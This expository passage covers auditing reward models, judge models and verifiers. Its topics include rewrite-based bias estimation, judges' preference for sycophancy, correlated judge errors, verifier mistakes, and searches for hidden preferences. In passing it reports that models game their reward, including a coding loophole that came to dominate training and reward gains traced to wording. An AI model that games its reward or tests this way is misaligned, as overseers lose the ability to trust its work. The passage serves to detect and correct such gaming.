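Language models can do the editing, but they tend to change other things too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show this in *RATE* with movie reviews and a reward model. They added typos to reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite each one to begin with a consonant and change nothing else. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 because GPT-4o had also corrected the spelling. From that comparison alone, a reader would conclude that opening with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

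RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) rewrites the text a second time to restore the original feature. The second rewrite of the review began with a vowel again, had no typos and scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero, which is presumably correct. RATE's average estimate stayed near zero as Reber and colleagues added more typos, while the estimates from single rewrites and from unedited reviews became less accurate.

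In simple comparisons, several leading reward models seemed to strongly favor long answers, but the effects were much smaller when measured with RATE. Some of the apparent preference for length must therefore come from other features that long answers tend to have.

Reber and colleagues prove that two rewrites give the right answer on average under two conditions. The side effects of editing must not depend on whether the edit adds or removes the feature, and they must change the score by the same amount in either case. A pass-or-fail verdict can easily violate the second condition. For example, corrected spelling may lift a hesitant answer over the pass mark but not change the verdict on a confident answer that already passed.

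The first condition fails when features are naturally linked. Removing the hedges from an answer makes it more confident but also shorter, and restoring them makes it longer again, so the second rewrite doesn't cancel the difference in length. *Reward Bias Substitution* names confidence and sycophancy as the features most likely to be coupled with length. A developer can check for a length difference by measuring both sets of rewrites, but there will be some side effects that nobody thought to measure.

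Editing works better for habits of style than for habits that change what a program does. For example, removing the special cases from a program usually changes its output, and possibly its true quality. But if a wrong program stays wrong without its special cases and the tests now reject it, the special cases caused the false positive.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used RATE's double rewrites to compare reward models, judge models and people. For each of five features, three people voted on each of 100 pairs. Judge models chose the more sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. A developer who replaces raters with a judge may therefore introduce a bias that the raters didn't have. The prompts were opinions, such as the view that modern art is lazy, so the result is weak evidence of how people treat flattering answers that are factually wrong.

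The same kind of pair can help repair a reward model. The researchers fine-tuned reward models on extra examples in which the version with the exaggerated feature loses. This cut the average gap between the models' and people's preferences for the five features from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points.

Researchers can also edit a model's answers to test what it gained from training. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a model was trained against a process reward model, which scores each step of reasoning. When the experimenters rephrased the trained model's answers, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared. Much of the gain thus seems to have come from wording, unless the rephrasing also damaged the reasoning.

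### Correlation is enough for selection

A habit can spread even if edits show that it has no effect on the filter. The odds rule depends on how often the filter accepts traces with and without the habit, whatever the reason. Suppose a coding agent tends to write "Let me double-check" when it is already close to a solution. The tests don't check for the phrase, but if 70% of the traces that contain it pass, compared with 50% of the rest, R is 1.4. The phrase becomes more common because it tends to appear in attempts that pass.

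This requires that the model can produce more of those attempts. If the phrase correlates with success only because the agent uses it on easy tasks, training won't necessarily make it more common on any task. Within-task ratios exclude such cases.

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) also note that a model trained on people's votes can learn a feature that did not cause anyone's choice. In the Community Alignment data, answers that emphasized sustainability had a win rate 34 percentage points lower, after adjusting for length. Movva and colleagues read some of the examples and concluded that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. Hostility to the subject is an unlikely explanation, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A model trained on these votes might still avoid the subject when it is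 relevant.

The acceptance ratio is therefore the right measure for a forecast, while edits help the developer choose a remedy. If the filter responds to the habit itself, the developer should repair the filter. If the habit merely accompanies success, a better filter may favor it just as much, and the developer would have to change the data, for example by giving traces with the habit less weight.

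### Audits that share the filter's blind spot

All of these checks need a reliable measure of true quality. A second judge model may not provide one, because judge models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine judge models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli scored their answers on 1,000 items against the majority verdict of 100 people on each item. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time.

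A formula from survey statistics converts the average correlation between the judges' errors, ρ, into an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With k = 9 judges and ρ = 0.391, the panel has 2.18 effective votes. More judges of this kind would hardly help, because the number cannot exceed 1/ρ, about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. Shared difficulty accounted for only a small part of the problem. Some of the sentences are ambiguous, so a few of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But the judges also had only 2.0 effective votes when they compared pairs of answers.

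Accurate judges can still make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from different companies. Each was 91% to 93% accurate on a set of answer pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56.

Suppose the filter and the auditor are both judge models that are wrong 8% of the time, and their errors have a correlation of 0.56. The auditor would then catch only about 40% of the filter's mistakes. The open-weight models that Hossain and colleagues tested were wrong about 34% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the stronger judges. At those rates, a weaker auditor would catch about 55% of the filter's mistakes. It would also dispute a third of the filter's correct verdicts, so people would have to settle many false alarms.

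Judges whose errors have a low average correlation can still share a blind spot for one habit. Hossain and colleagues show that when errors are concentrated in a subgroup of judges, the measured correlation can fall while majority votes become less reliable. They recommend estimating accuracy and shared errors on a small set of trusted examples. To audit a habit, that set should include plenty of traces that show it.

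In the hardest group of problems in Rao and colleagues' experiment, the mathematicians found 49% of accepted solutions to be wrong, while one judge model put the figure at 24.4% and another at 12.6%. Both judges found more errors in the harder groups, so they could rank the groups even though they missed at least half of the errors.

Similarly, an agent that tests its own verifier may miss the verifier's mistakes. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, asked 19 models to write verifiers for 222 agent tasks. The best model's verifiers accepted 70.2% of valid solutions and the worst model's 21.1%, while every model's verifiers rejected at least 79% of invalid ones. In one banking task, a verifier whose list of permitted tools left out a harmless query rejected all nine valid solutions. The agent's own test solution didn't use that query, so it could not have exposed the mistake.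 Yin and colleagues recommend confirming that a correct solution passes and then trying other solutions that the task allows. Otherwise such a verifier would select for whichever way of working its author expected.

### Searching for habits that nobody listed

Movva and colleagues look for habits the developer did not already have in mind, using data where people chose between two answers. They convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one list from the other. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each input with a few features from a limited set, on these differences. It learns 32 features that capture how the answers in a pair tend to differ, with an average of four active per pair.

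A language model reads a few examples of each feature and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies that description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers discard the feature if the resulting labels don't match it. A regression then estimates how much each remaining feature changes an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant.

On Chatbot Arena, the strongest feature was refusing the user's request, which lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points. The winning answers were often unsafe. Movva and colleagues reversed the votes on up to 1,000 of the pairs that showed this feature most strongly and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test was 46.2%, compared with 8.9% for one trained on the original votes, and its other abilities were about the same. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025), which describes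 an earlier method that prompts a language model to propose principles, did not find these unsafe preferences when Movva and colleagues compared it with their own method.

Preferences differed widely between datasets. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to win on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but less likely in HH-RLHF, so a list of habits compiled for one filter may be misleading for another.

A similar search should work on a verifier's logs, where each pair would be an accepted and a rejected attempt at the same task. It would find features that predict acceptance, whether because attempts with those features are better or because the verifier makes mistakes. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, partly because the numerical representations they used are unlikely to capture correctness. A developer would therefore still need an audit to check whether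 attempts with a given feature are correct often enough to justify their acceptance rate.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) generates possible explanations for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs of answers, then keeps those that hold up when a language model edits the answers to test them. This left six biases, which the paper describes as more concrete than broad labels such as length or confidence. Fine-tuning on edited pairs made three reward models more resistant to such cues.

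A search like this will turn up some features by luck. If a developer tests 32 features unrelated to acceptance, each at the usual 5% level, at least one will look significant about 80% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, which here gives 0.16%. A simpler safeguard is to search half of the tasks and test the few best candidates on the other half. The second half also gives a fairer estimate of R, because chance tends to exaggerate the effects of features that stand out in a search.

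A confirmed feature may still be legitimate. *Coding or Cheating?* flagged one pattern in every model's work on a particular task, but concluded that ordinary engineering was the more reasonable interpretation.

Rare habits are the hardest to find this way. Most of the features that Movva and colleagues highlight appear in at least 4% of pairs, and the earlier search for three-word phrases in arithmetic answers started at 5% of traces. But the loophole that became dominant in a coding model within 200 steps began at 0.09%. Suppose a habit appears in one trace in 1,000, and the filter accepts half of all other traces. If the developer tests 1,000 features with the Bonferroni correction, 14 acceptances out of 14 would not be significant, but 15 out of 15 would be. The developer would therefore need a batch of about 15,000 traces to detect even a hack that always passes the filter.

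More data would not reveal a habit that appears in every trace, because there would be no traces without it for comparison. Movva and colleagues found that the way developers generate answers largely determines which preferences a dataset can measure. Answers sampled from 21 different models varied in style and in willingness to discuss a topic, while answers from one model prompted for diverse values varied more in content. Adding traces from other models to a batch could therefore expose habits that one model always shows.
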